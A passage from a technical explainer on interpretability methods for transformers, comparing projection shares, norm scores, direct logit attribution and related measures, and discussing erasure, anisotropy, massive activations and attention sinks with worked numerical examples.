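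Dividing by ||y||² doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a single sum, but it matters when averaging shares over many sums. Cunningham and Muça Cirone score a token by averaging its contribution to its own position and all later ones. If its share were 0.1 at nine positions and 20 at a tenth, where the output vector was very short, the average would be 2.09. A single head's output can be this short when, for instance, the head attends mostly to an attention sink. In their deletion tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone divide by the squared length of all the heads' combined output, which makes such extremes less likely.

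### The same formula in regression

Statisticians have argued about negative shares for decades. Regression predicts a quantity, such as a house's price, by multiplying variables by fitted coefficients and adding the results. For N houses, each variable is a vector of N entries, and the predictions form a vector ŷ = b_1 x_1 + … + b_p x_p. Researchers often want to know how much each variable contributed.

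In 1960 Hoffman proposed what is now usually called Pratt's measure, and Pratt defended it in 1987. Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008) describe its geometry in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*. They subtract each variable's mean, project each vector b_j x_j onto ŷ, and divide the signed length of the projection by the length of ŷ, which gives exactly the projection share.

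Most criticism of the measure concerns its negative values. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, calls non-negative shares indispensable and so drops the measure. Zuber and Strimmer (2010), in *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores*, call its negative values and its unclear relationship to the original prediction equation "two severe defects". In *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping writes that critics "almost ridiculed" it for its negative shares. She also notes that a variable with a non-zero coefficient can get a share of zero, which corresponds to the perpendicular vector above.

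Pratt showed that only his measure meets a certain set of requirements. One is that replacing a group of variables with an equivalent set of combinations of them should not change the group's importance relative to the other variables. Grömping considers this unreasonable when the group is correlated with other variables, because the replacement also changes those correlations. Her objection is weaker for a transformer, because regrouping a set of summands doesn't change their total, and later layers receive only the total.

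Pratt's justification covers only cases in which all the shares are positive. According to Thomas, Zhu and colleagues, he took a negative value as a sign that the situation was "too complex for a single measure". Advocates of the measure have since tried to explain these values. *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, 1998) showed that large negative shares arise only when the variables are strongly correlated with each other, which makes the fitted coefficients unreliable. In one example, a share close to −1 became slightly positive under ridge regression, a method that shrinks unstable coefficients. Thomas, Zhu and colleagues conclude that only some negative shares are false.

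Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018), in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, replied to Grömping that Pratt's measure is the only one in her review that combines a theoretical definition of importance with simple estimation. Schreck and Wiesenfarth (2022), in *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model*, accept negative shares because a variable can lower the total variance through its negative correlation with others.

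Part of this dispute does not apply to transformers. A regression coefficient is estimated from limited data, so a negative share may result from estimation error. The summands in a transformer are vectors the network computed, not estimates, so c does point against y in the worked sum.

Grömping prefers an alternative called LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, which is less suited to a transformer. LMG is also a Shapley value, but it refits the regression for every subset of variables and scores each subset by the variance that subset explains with its own best coefficients. Adding a variable can never lower this score, so no share is negative.

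Applying the idea to the worked sum means rescaling the vectors in each subset to come as close as possible to y. By my own calculation, replacing coefficients with free multipliers in this way,

 the shares are 0.46 for a, 0.40 for d, and 0.07 each for b and c. Vectors b and c get the same share because refitting could turn c around, and d's share is twice its projection share because refitting could stretch it. LMG therefore measures how useful each direction could be, while the projection share measures what each vector added in this particular sum.

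### Dropping the sign

Many analyses need non-negative numbers, and one can get them by taking absolute values or by clipping. Both methods lose information.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank tokens by absolute share, and they also divide the absolute shares by their total to measure how concentrated a head's contributions are. In the worked sum this gives 0.39 for a, 0.28 for b, 0.22 for c and 0.11 for d. These numbers don't show that c opposes the output. They also don't add when terms are merged, since b and c total 0.50 as separate terms but get 0.10 as a single term.

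Absolute values make sense for finding vectors whose removal would change the output's component along y, because removing c changes it twice as much as removing d. But a deletion test that ranks tokens by absolute value can't show whether the signs are meaningful, because the ranking doesn't use them.

Clipping is useful in ALTI, which multiplies the score tables of successive layers. With clipping, every row of each table contains non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The same is true of the product, so one can read its entries as proportions. The drawback is that a zero removes every path that passes through it. If b carried information from an earlier word, that word would get no credit along the path through b, even though b's projection share is 0.50.

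Clipping projection shares instead keeps b but still removes c. The remaining shares add up to 1.40, and dividing by that total lowers a's share from 0.70 to 0.50. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, as 1.40 and −0.40, avoids this, but those totals also depend on how the vectors are grouped. Merging b and c changes the totals to 1.00 and 0, and only their sum stays the same.

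## Scoring a vector by its effect on a predicted word

The projection share compares a summand with the sum it belongs to, regardless of what the network later does with that sum. At the end of the network, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every word it might produce. We can therefore measure how much a summand raised or lowered one word's score by projecting the summand onto the direction that stands for that word.

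### The logit as a sum of dot products

To choose its next word from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, a language model multiplies the final residual vector y by a learned unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token. The column for word w is that word's output direction, u_w, and the dot product y · u_w is the word's logit. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Because y is a sum, so is the logit:

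logit_w = y · u_w = z_1 · u_w + z_2 · u_w + … + z_m · u_w

Each term is the logit contribution of one summand. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

Suppose the sum from the worked example, y = (4, 2), is the final residual vector, and the vocabulary has only two words, with output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last column is word 1's score minus word 2's, which the next part explains.

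| Summand | Word 1, (1, 0) | Word 2, (0, 1) | Word 1 minus word 2, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b = (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| c = (0, −4) | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| d = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Vector b has a single projection share, 0.50, but its logit contribution depends on the word. It adds 5 to word 2's logit and nothing to word 1's. A vector perpendicular to y has a projection share of zero but can still change the logits. For example, (−2, 4) would add 4 to word 2's logit and subtract 2 from word 1's.

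Logit contributions are amounts rather than shares. The formula doesn't divide by ||y||², so a short y doesn't inflate them. As with projection shares, a merged vector's contribution is the sum of its parts' contributions, so b and c together add 1 to word 2's logit.

The method is "direct" because it counts only what a vector adds to the final sum. A vector that a head adds in layer 3 may also change what layers 4 and above compute, but the method counts those effects as part of the later components' contributions.

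### One word against another

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For any two words w and f,

log(P_w / P_f) = logit_w − logit_f

Adding 10 to every logit changes no probability, so a summand that adds 10 to one word's logit has no effect on the prediction if it also adds 10 to all the others. This is why *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) analyzes the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

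To explain why a model gave one word w (the target) a higher logit than another word f (the foil), we project each summand onto u_w − u_f. In the table, word 1's logit is 2 higher than word 2's, which makes word 1 about 7.4 times as likely. Summand c contributes most to this difference because it lowers word 2's logit, even though it adds nothing to word 1's logit and has a negative projection share.

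For example, in "A report about the Impressionists has", many things in the context make some form of the verb likely. Contrasting "has" with "have" removes what the two forms share and leaves whatever made the model choose the singular. What the scores measure therefore depends on which foil, or contrasting word, the analyst chooses. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) avoids this choice by subtracting the average output direction of the whole vocabulary.

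Looking only at the contrast between two words can also hide a vector's effect, because a vector that raises both words equally has zero projection onto the difference between their directions. Its effect does show up along their sum. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a one-layer model with two heads that has to pick the right one of two names, and projects each component onto both names' directions, their sum and their difference. One head mainly added signal, while the other suppressed the wrong name.

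### Freezing the final normalization

Most models normalize the final residual vector before unembedding it. Direct logit attribution freezes the divisor in this step too. The contributions then add up to the true logit, apart from bias terms, but each vector's contribution may differ greatly from the effect of removing that vector.

Suppose, in the worked sum, that a simplified normalization only divides by the Euclidean length. Word 1's logit is 4 / 4.47 = 0.89, and a's frozen contribution is 3 / 4.47 = 0.67. Removing a leaves (1, 1), whose normalized logit for word 1 is 0.71, so the logit falls by only 0.19. The fall is smaller than the frozen contribution because the remaining vector is much shorter, so normalization divides it by 1.41 instead of 4.47.

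*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. The researchers subtracted each head's output from the final residual vector, normalized the remainder, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The average gap between the frozen contributions and these direct effects was 49% of the effects' average size. The error disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the model with a fixed number in place of each standard deviation.

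Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the divisor. Confidence neurons in the last MLP block have large output weights but change all the logits by similar amounts, so they barely affect the difference between any two words' logits while the divisor is frozen. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. Prediction error rose in the original model but not in the version without normalization.

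The opposite error happens with a vector that points exactly along y. Removing (2, 1) from (4, 2) changes no normalized logit, because the remainder points the same way, but the frozen method still gives (2, 1) 0.45 of word 1's logit. *READ* (2026), which attributes a video model's outputs to parts of its input, objects to the plain output direction for this reason. The logit is sensitive only to the part of that direction perpendicular to the residual stream, and the parallel part made up 32 to 44% of the direction in the paper's measurements.

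Another problem with using only the perpendicular part is that the scores no longer add up to the logit. For word 1, that part is (0.2, −0.4), and its dot products with a, b, c and d are 0.2, −2, 1.6 and 0.2, which add up to zero. *READ* instead averages the sensitive direction over the residual stream's path through each block, so each block's score equals the change in the normalized logit as the block adds its output. However, the score then depends on what earlier blocks have already added, just as a summand's score can depend on whether it is added first or last.

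### Tracing logits back to the input

A logit contribution belongs to a vector in some layer, not to a single input token. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combine direct logit attribution with ALTI to trace the contributions back to the input. Their method, ALTI-Logit, has four steps:

1. In each layer, split the attention block's output at the final position into one vector for each attended position j. The dot product of that vector with u_w is position j's logit contribution, which can be negative.
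2. Multiply ALTI's tables of distance scores for all the layers below. The product gives the share m_{j,s} of input token s in the vector at position j.
3. Multiply each position's logit contribution by the share of token s in that position, and add the results over all positions.
4. Add the totals from all layers.

In their example, the model predicts "time", and two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits in one layer. The input word "upon" makes up 1/2 of the first position's vector and 1/4 of the second's, so it contributes 10 · 1/2 + 4 · 1/4 = 6 logits. The other input tokens contribute the remaining 8. A simpler version, called Logit, skips the tracing and assigns each position's full contribution to the input token at that position. For contrastive targets, the score is the score for w minus the score for f.

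The token scores don't sum to the whole logit, because they include the contributions of the attention blocks but not those of the MLP blocks or the final position's own embedding. The equations also leave out the final normalization.

A bigger limitation is that only the first step uses signs. The second step traces contributions using clipped distances, which are never negative and don't depend on the predicted word. Suppose the worked sum is now the vector at an earlier position, and a head in the next layer copies it unchanged to the final position, adding 2 to word 2's logit. The distance scores of the four tokens are 0.80, 0, 0 and 0.20, so ALTI-Logit gives them 1.6, 0, 0 and 0.4 logits. Following the four vectors through the head gives 1, 5, −4 and 0. ALTI-Logit assigns zero to both the largest positive contribution and the only negative one, and it gives 0.4 logits to d, whose vector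 adds nothing to word 2's logit.

A token can still receive a negative score, but only through a position whose total contribution is negative. Every other token with a share in that position then also gets a negative amount from it. ALTI-Logit often ranked grammatically decisive words highly in its original tests, so this loss doesn't necessarily ruin the ranking. Another method, DecompX, passes each token's vector through the layers instead of reducing it to a share.

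### When later heads erase an earlier head's output

Direct logit attribution can mislead even when the normalization causes no trouble. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-entry residual stream. One of its early heads adds a vector that later heads mostly remove. The researchers call this erasure and see it as memory management that frees space in the residual stream for other information.

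They measured it with the projection ratio:

PR(x, z) = (x · z) / ||z||²

Here z is the early head's output and x is the vector being checked for it. The formula resembles the projection share but divides by the summand's squared length instead of the total's, so it measures how much of z is present in x rather than how much of x came from z. A ratio of 1 means that x's component along z equals z, and a negative ratio means that this component points in the opposite direction to z. In the worked sum, PR(c, b) = −20 / 25 = −0.8, so c removes 80% of b.

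The researchers ran GELU-4L on 300 samples of its training data and looked for each component's output in the residual stream at every later stage. The clearest case was L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero). The median ratio stayed near 1 from the point where the head added its output until the attention block of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block had consistently negative ratios. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output, with the middle half of cases between 70.0% and 112.8%.

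To test whether the erasing heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors these heads use to compute their values, but left it in place for the rest of the model. The ratio after the attention block rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the six heads' individual ratios went close to zero. So the heads remove L0H2's vector in response to receiving it, and their outputs don't just happen to point in the opposite direction.

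The researchers next measured the effect on logit contributions, comparing the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 training samples. They isolated the part of the erasing heads' output that came from reading L0H2 by taking the difference between a normal run and a run without L0H2's output. The contribution of this part correlated with L0H2's own contribution at −0.702, and the best-fit line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The researchers' earlier forum post, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, reports a correlation of only −0.159 when the heads' whole output is used. They suggest that the heads also do much unrelated work. A simple comparison of the heads' scores could therefore miss the erasure.

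Finally, they built prompts on which the method gives a misleading answer. They picked four tokens whose output directions lined up with L0H2's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore) and wrote a prompt that made each one the model's top prediction. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. By direct logit attribution, L0H2 contributed substantially to these preferences. They then replaced the head's input with 300 pieces of unrelated text. L0H2's contribution hardly changed, while those of four other high-scoring heads changed a lot.

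They conclude that L0H2 did not directly contribute to the predictions. The replacement test alone shows only that the head's contribution didn't depend on the prompt. A head that always favored "bottom" over "top" by the same amount would give the same result while still affecting the logits. The conclusion also needs the erasure measurements, which show that most of what L0H2 adds is gone before the end of the model.

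The erasing heads' scores are also misleading. These heads appear to oppose "bottom", which L0H2 appears to support, but they would remove the same vector whatever the right answer was.

### Correct terms, wrong reading

With the divisor frozen, L0H2's positive contribution and the erasing heads' negative ones do add up, along with the other terms, to the logit. If b adds 5 to word 2's logit and c subtracts 4, the net result is 1, whether c erased b or the two vectors arose independently. It is therefore a mistake to read the 5 as b's effect on the prediction, or the −4 as evidence that c suppresses word 2.

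Merging the vectors before interpreting them would avoid this error, because logit contributions add exactly. But the sum doesn't show which vectors to merge, since the four vectors could be the same even if c had nothing to do with b. An analyst has to know how c was produced. Janiak and colleagues' subtraction experiment shows this for one early head. With attention weights and divisors frozen, the part of a later head's output that comes from an earlier head's vector is well defined and can be counted toward the earlier head. The output of an MLP block can't be split exactly this way.

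The reply therefore supports the formula, but not the common practice of ranking heads by their logit contributions and studying the top ones separately. Removing normalization doesn't help either. The direct effect that Baroni and colleagues compute also subtracts a vector at the end, after any erasure, and leaves the erasing heads' outputs in place.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious contributions can cancel out. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's activation during a run so that the measurement includes the effect on later layers. A negative contribution can hold up when the component's output is replaced. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid, and finds heads that lower the logits of digits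 already present in a column or row. Replacing two such heads' outputs with their averages gave suppression effects of 1.43 and 1.69 logits in the regions the heads cover, compared with −0.17 and −0.22 in controls.

### Opposing contributions in larger models

The GELU-4L study covers one head in one small model. Oskin measured opposing contributions in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using components much smaller than a head, namely single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. At the median, the contributions against the predicted token added up to seven times the net contribution. This is far more cancellation than in the worked sum, but it may not all be erasure, since two vectors can cancel even if neither was produced in response to the other.

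Oskin reports that the two lowest layers of the main model, which has GPT-2 Small's architecture, erase the input token's vector and move the information to other directions. When Oskin added new vectors before the second layer, they kept about a tenth of their direction at the output, while those added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

So much cancellation makes it hard to count the components behind a prediction. In the main model, a median of 53 components reached 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971 of the model's 46,080 components. Oskin prefers the smaller count. In the worked sum, though, b alone exceeds 90% of word 2's net logit of 2, so a count that stops there leaves out c, which cancels most of b. The smaller count therefore needs support from removal experiments. Oskin found that removing the 13 highest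 contributors was typically enough to change the prediction, while removing 13 random components rarely changed it.

In the same experiments, the components' individual contributions overstated the effect of removing them. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components and let the others recompute, the predicted token's logit fell by 42 to 50% of the sum of the removed components' contributions. Erasure would produce this kind of shortfall. For example, if c removes 80% of whatever b adds, deleting b also shrinks c to zero, so word 2's logit falls by 1 instead of 5.

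Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which later components change their behavior after a removal and partly compensate for it. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this in several model families when they removed single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. We can't tell from the size of the shortfall alone whether later components added new support for the word or stopped erasing existing support.

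## Why the scores rank tokens differently in trained models

The scores disagree on the worked sum because its vectors have different lengths and directions. If all of a head's projected value vectors had the same length, the norm score would rank tokens as the attention weights do. If all the summands had the same positive cosine with the output vector, the projection share would rank them as the norm score does. Researchers have found that both lengths and directions vary widely in several trained models, so the scores can rank tokens differently there too.

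### Shared directions

The vectors in a transformer's residual stream often point in a narrow range of directions. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between vectors from randomly chosen tokens. The average is near 0 if the vectors are spread evenly over all directions and near 1 if they point in almost the same direction.

Ferrando and colleagues measured average cosines in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on 500 short texts. The averages were high for the outputs of the attention blocks, though less so in BERT. They were much lower for the summands of those outputs, and close to zero in the early layers. Ferrando and colleagues gave this difference as their first reason for replacing the norm score.

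Outputs can point in similar directions even when the vectors summed to make them don't, because averaging shrinks the parts that the vectors don't share. Suppose a large set of vectors all have the same length, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.2. The average of 50 of them and the average of 50 others then have a cosine of about 0.93.

Newer models can be even more anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. But the average depends on the model and on which vectors are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's vector across different prompts and reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama model and a Mistral model, and about 0.8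 for Pythia.

Anisotropy affects the projection share when the output vector is the whole residual stream. Suppose each output is y = m + r, where m is the same for every token and r varies between tokens and is perpendicular to m. If the average cosine between outputs is 0.99, r accounts for about 1% of y's squared length. A summand equal to r then has a projection share of about 0.01, even though it supplies everything that distinguishes this output from the others. Its norm score is also low, but less so, because its length is about a tenth of y's. Projecting onto r instead of y would give this summand a share of 1.

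### Outlier coordinates

Some models also have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found that one of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's sentence vectors accounts for 41% of their variance. The average cosine between the vectors of two random sentences was 0.996.

Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, Manhattan distance had a higher rank correlation with the reference similarity ratings than cosine did, by 0.028 on average. In the other ten, no measure improved noticeably on cosine. Removing the ten directions with the most variance eliminated 87% of the best alternative's advantage over cosine in the first group, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%.

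This indirectly supports Ferrando and colleagues' second reason for using Manhattan distance, which is that squaring gives outlier coordinates too much weight. The support is only indirect because Parupudi compared sentences with each other, not summands with their sum. A coordinate that is useless for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing may still matter to the model's computation.

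The most extreme outliers are called massive activations. The working definition in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) requires a model's largest activation to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates and at a few token positions, mainly the first.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the extreme values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add these values, which stay in the residual stream until late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. Qwen3-8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The 14th adds the extreme values, and the 70th and 72nd remove them. Researchers are still studying what makes a token develop them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them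 to a single coordinate in the input of one MLP block.

A simplified example shows how much the scores can differ for such a token. Suppose an early block adds 2,000 to one coordinate, a late block subtracts 1,999 from it, and all the other components together add 1 to each of 4,000 other coordinates. We can score the residual stream before the late block runs and again at the end.

| Stage | Summand | Norm share | Distance score | Projection share |
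|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Early block | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.999 |
| Midway | Everything else | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| End | Early block | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| End | Late block | 0.49 | 0 | −0.50 |
| End | Everything else | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Midway through the model, the norm score and the projection share both attribute nearly the whole vector to the early block, while the distance score attributes two thirds of it to everything else. At the end, the two blocks behave like b and c in the worked sum. The norm score ranks them far above the rest, although together they add only 1 to a single coordinate.

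### Length and direction in Llama-3.1-8B

Most tokens don't have massive activations, but the scores can still rank them differently. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the three factors of the projection share (attention weight, relative norm and cosine) in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

The cosine between a projected value vector and the output averaged about 0.012. The shares in each sum still add up to 1, so the positive ones must outweigh the negative ones. The average cosine can be near zero because it counts every pair of tokens equally, including the many with almost no attention. Strongly positive and strongly negative cosines can also average to near zero, so the average doesn't establish Cunningham and Muça Cirone's suggestion that the vectors point in random directions. Their plots show cosines and lengths varying widely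 among tokens with the same attention weight, particularly when that weight is below 0.2. The norm score therefore gives similar values to many tokens that reinforce the output and many that oppose it.

They also calculated the correlations between the three factors, using the logarithms of their absolute values over 32 sequences of 128 tokens. Attention had a correlation of −0.287 with relative norm and 0.147 with cosine, and relative norm had a correlation of −0.070 with cosine. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variance, so a token's attention weight is a poor predictor of its vector's length, and neither is a good predictor of how closely the vector lines up with the output.

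Taking the absolute value of the cosine removes its sign, so the correlation of 0.147 doesn't show whether heavily attended tokens tend to reinforce the output or oppose it. The correlations also pool all heads, layers and positions, whereas a ranking compares tokens within one sum. The factors could be more closely related within individual heads than they are overall.

Next, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well one or two of the formula's factors predict the projection share. They fitted the share as a constant times a single factor or the product of two. The table gives R², the fraction of the variance in projection shares that each fit explains.

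| Factors used | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The predictors are factors of the projection share, so multiplying all three would give an R² of exactly 1. These results show how much information about the share is lost by leaving a factor out, but they can't show that the share measures a token's importance to the model.

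For later tokens, leaving out the length loses 17% of the variance and leaving out the cosine loses 42%, so the norm score (attention times length) differs from the projection share mainly because it ignores direction. Results were similar on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 0.587 for the norm score and 0.863 for attention times cosine.

When the first token is included, the order reverses and length matters more than direction. Across all tokens, attention times norm explains 0.489 and attention times cosine explains 0.305. This is probably because the first token receives a lot of attention but has a short value vector, so a predictor that ignores length greatly overstates its contribution.

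The fit behind the R² of 0.579 pools many sums, and some of the variation comes from differences between output lengths, which don't affect how tokens rank within a sum. The R² therefore doesn't mean that the rankings by norm score and projection share agree 58%. Rank correlations calculated separately for each sum would measure the disagreement more directly.

Entropy measurements also suggest that direction matters more than length among later tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated the entropy of each score, which is lower when a few tokens account for most of the total. With the first token excluded, the average entropy was 2.61 for attention, 2.58 for norm-weighted attention and 2.27 for absolute projection shares. Weighting by length hardly changed how concentrated the scores were, but including direction made them noticeably more so.

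### The first token

The largest disagreement concerns the first token, which is usually an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged its scores over all positions, heads and layers:

| Score of the first token | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Projection share | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

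In the 8B model, the first token receives 71% of the attention, but its projection share of the output is only 14%. The paper concludes that accounting for vector length corrects most of the overestimate from attention weights in every model, and that accounting for direction corrects it further.

The table supports this conclusion only partly. The 3B and 8B columns are identical to three decimal places, although the entropies published alongside them differ. One column is probably a copying error, and the 3B column is more likely to be wrong because the text quotes the same figures for the 8B model. In the 1B model, the first token's projection share is higher than its norm-weighted figure, so including direction raises its score instead of lowering it further.

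The last two rows may also not be comparable. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define norm-weighted attention as the attention weight times the vector's length, without dividing by a total. If the table follows that definition, 0.159 is an average length, not a fraction of the output, and the small gap between 0.159 and 0.142 is meaningless. Attention and projection share are comparable because each sums to 1 over the tokens.

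### Why the first token's vector is short

Kobayashi and colleagues had already found that separator tokens in BERT get high attention weights but have short vectors. In newer models, massive activations help explain the same pattern at the first token. When a block normalizes the vector of a token with massive activations, the few extreme coordinates become moderate and the rest shrink to almost nothing. Sun and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations have nearly the same vector after normalization, with cosines approaching 1.

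The first token's value vector is therefore almost the same whatever the text is. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama-2-7B, such tokens add nearly identical vectors at every position that attends to them. In effect, they supply a constant bias. A score of 0.142 for the first token may measure how much this bias contributes to the output rather than how much the first word of the text does.

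Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different types of normalization. Adding a second normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but attention sinks remained almost as common (44.7% by their measure, down from 46.0%). A model without extreme outliers can therefore still have a first token whose attention weight greatly exceeds its contribution.

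Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, confirmed the basic geometry in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The first token's value vector typically had 5 to 30% of the length of other value vectors in the same head. (They measured value vectors before the output matrix, so these are not lengths in the residual stream.)

A short vector can still have the highest norm score if its attention weight is high enough. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token had the largest product of attention weight and value length at each position. The first token had the largest product more often than any other token in 20 to 24% of the heads of Llama-2-7B, depending on the dataset, and in 60 to 61% of those of Llama-3.2-1B. Multiplying by length therefore doesn't reliably lower the first token's rank.

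### Opposing the other tokens without opposing the output

The first token's vector also points somewhat against those of later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, its cosine with their projected value vectors averaged about −0.2, while theirs had cosines of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found typical values of −0.1 to −0.2 for the first token in all five of their models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the first token actively suppresses information from the rest of the text.

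The first token's projection share is positive on average, meaning that it reinforces the output on average, even though it opposes everything else in the sum. Both can be true because the share compares a token with the output, not with the other tokens. If the first token gets most of the attention, the output points largely in its direction, which makes its share positive.

To illustrate the change with similar cosines, suppose the later tokens' projected value vectors have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.2, and the first token's vector has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. The first token gets attention weight α, and many later tokens share the rest equally.

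| Attention on the first token | Length of the output | First token's norm share | First token's projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first token has a negative projection share only when its attention weight is below 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, its share exceeds 1 because the later tokens' vectors point against the output. A Euclidean version of the distance score would give the first token a score of zero up to a weight of two thirds, because until then removing its vector makes the output longer.

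The published averages compare each token with the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so this single-head example can't reproduce the figure of 0.142. It does show that the mean share can be positive even when the shares at many positions are negative. The proportion of negative shares would be more informative about suppression.

The example also shows that a short value vector can matter, because a summand's influence depends on its length relative to the output's, and heads that attend mostly to a sink tend to have short outputs. At an attention weight of 0.75, the first token's summand has a length of 0.15, slightly more than the length of the whole output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reasons instead that a sink with a short value vector has limited influence on a head's output, even with a lot of attention.

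### When the output is shortest

If attending to the first token only diluted the other tokens with a vector close to zero, the output should keep getting shorter as the attention on that token rises. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found instead that the output is shortest at an intermediate level and then gets longer again, as in the example. They approximate the length of a head's output o as

||o|| ≈ √(α² ||p_1||² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)² κ²)

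where p_1 is the first token's projected value vector, κ is the length of the attention-weighted average of the other projected value vectors, and γ is the dot product of that average with p_1. The formula is the expansion of a squared sum of two vectors. It is approximate only because κ and γ vary from position to position and the model treats them as constants for each head. In most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the linear fits behind these constants had median R² values above 0.8 for κ and above 0.7 for γ.

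The length is smallest when

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ||p_1||²)

In the example, κ² is 0.2, γ is −0.04 and ||p_1||² is 0.04, so the minimum is at 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. The main text of their paper describes κ as the average length of the other vectors, but the derivation in its appendix uses the length of their average, which is smaller when the vectors point in different directions. Using the average length, which is 1 in the example, would wrongly place the minimum at 0.93.

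At the minimum, the first token's projection share equals its attention weight, as the table shows at 0.75. The output there is perpendicular to the difference between p_1 and the average of the other vectors. So p_1 and that average have the same dot product with the output, and their shares differ only because their attention weights do. This holds for any κ and γ that put the minimum between 0 and 1.

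The evidence that the first token opposes the others is the measured cosines and dot products, because the output's length can reach a minimum at an intermediate attention weight without opposition. If p_1 in the example were perpendicular to the average of the other vectors, γ would be 0 and there would still be a minimum, at a weight of 0.83. A negative γ moves the minimum to a lower attention weight and makes the output shorter there.

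### Shrinking the first token's vector

To test whether the first token's vector affects predictions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model and left the attention weights on it in place. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank.

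The first token therefore does more than absorb unused attention, and a vector with a low norm score can still matter. But the experiment doesn't show that the first token's vector matters because it points against the other tokens' vectors. If it supplies a constant bias that later layers depend on, shrinking it would also raise perplexity, whatever its direction.

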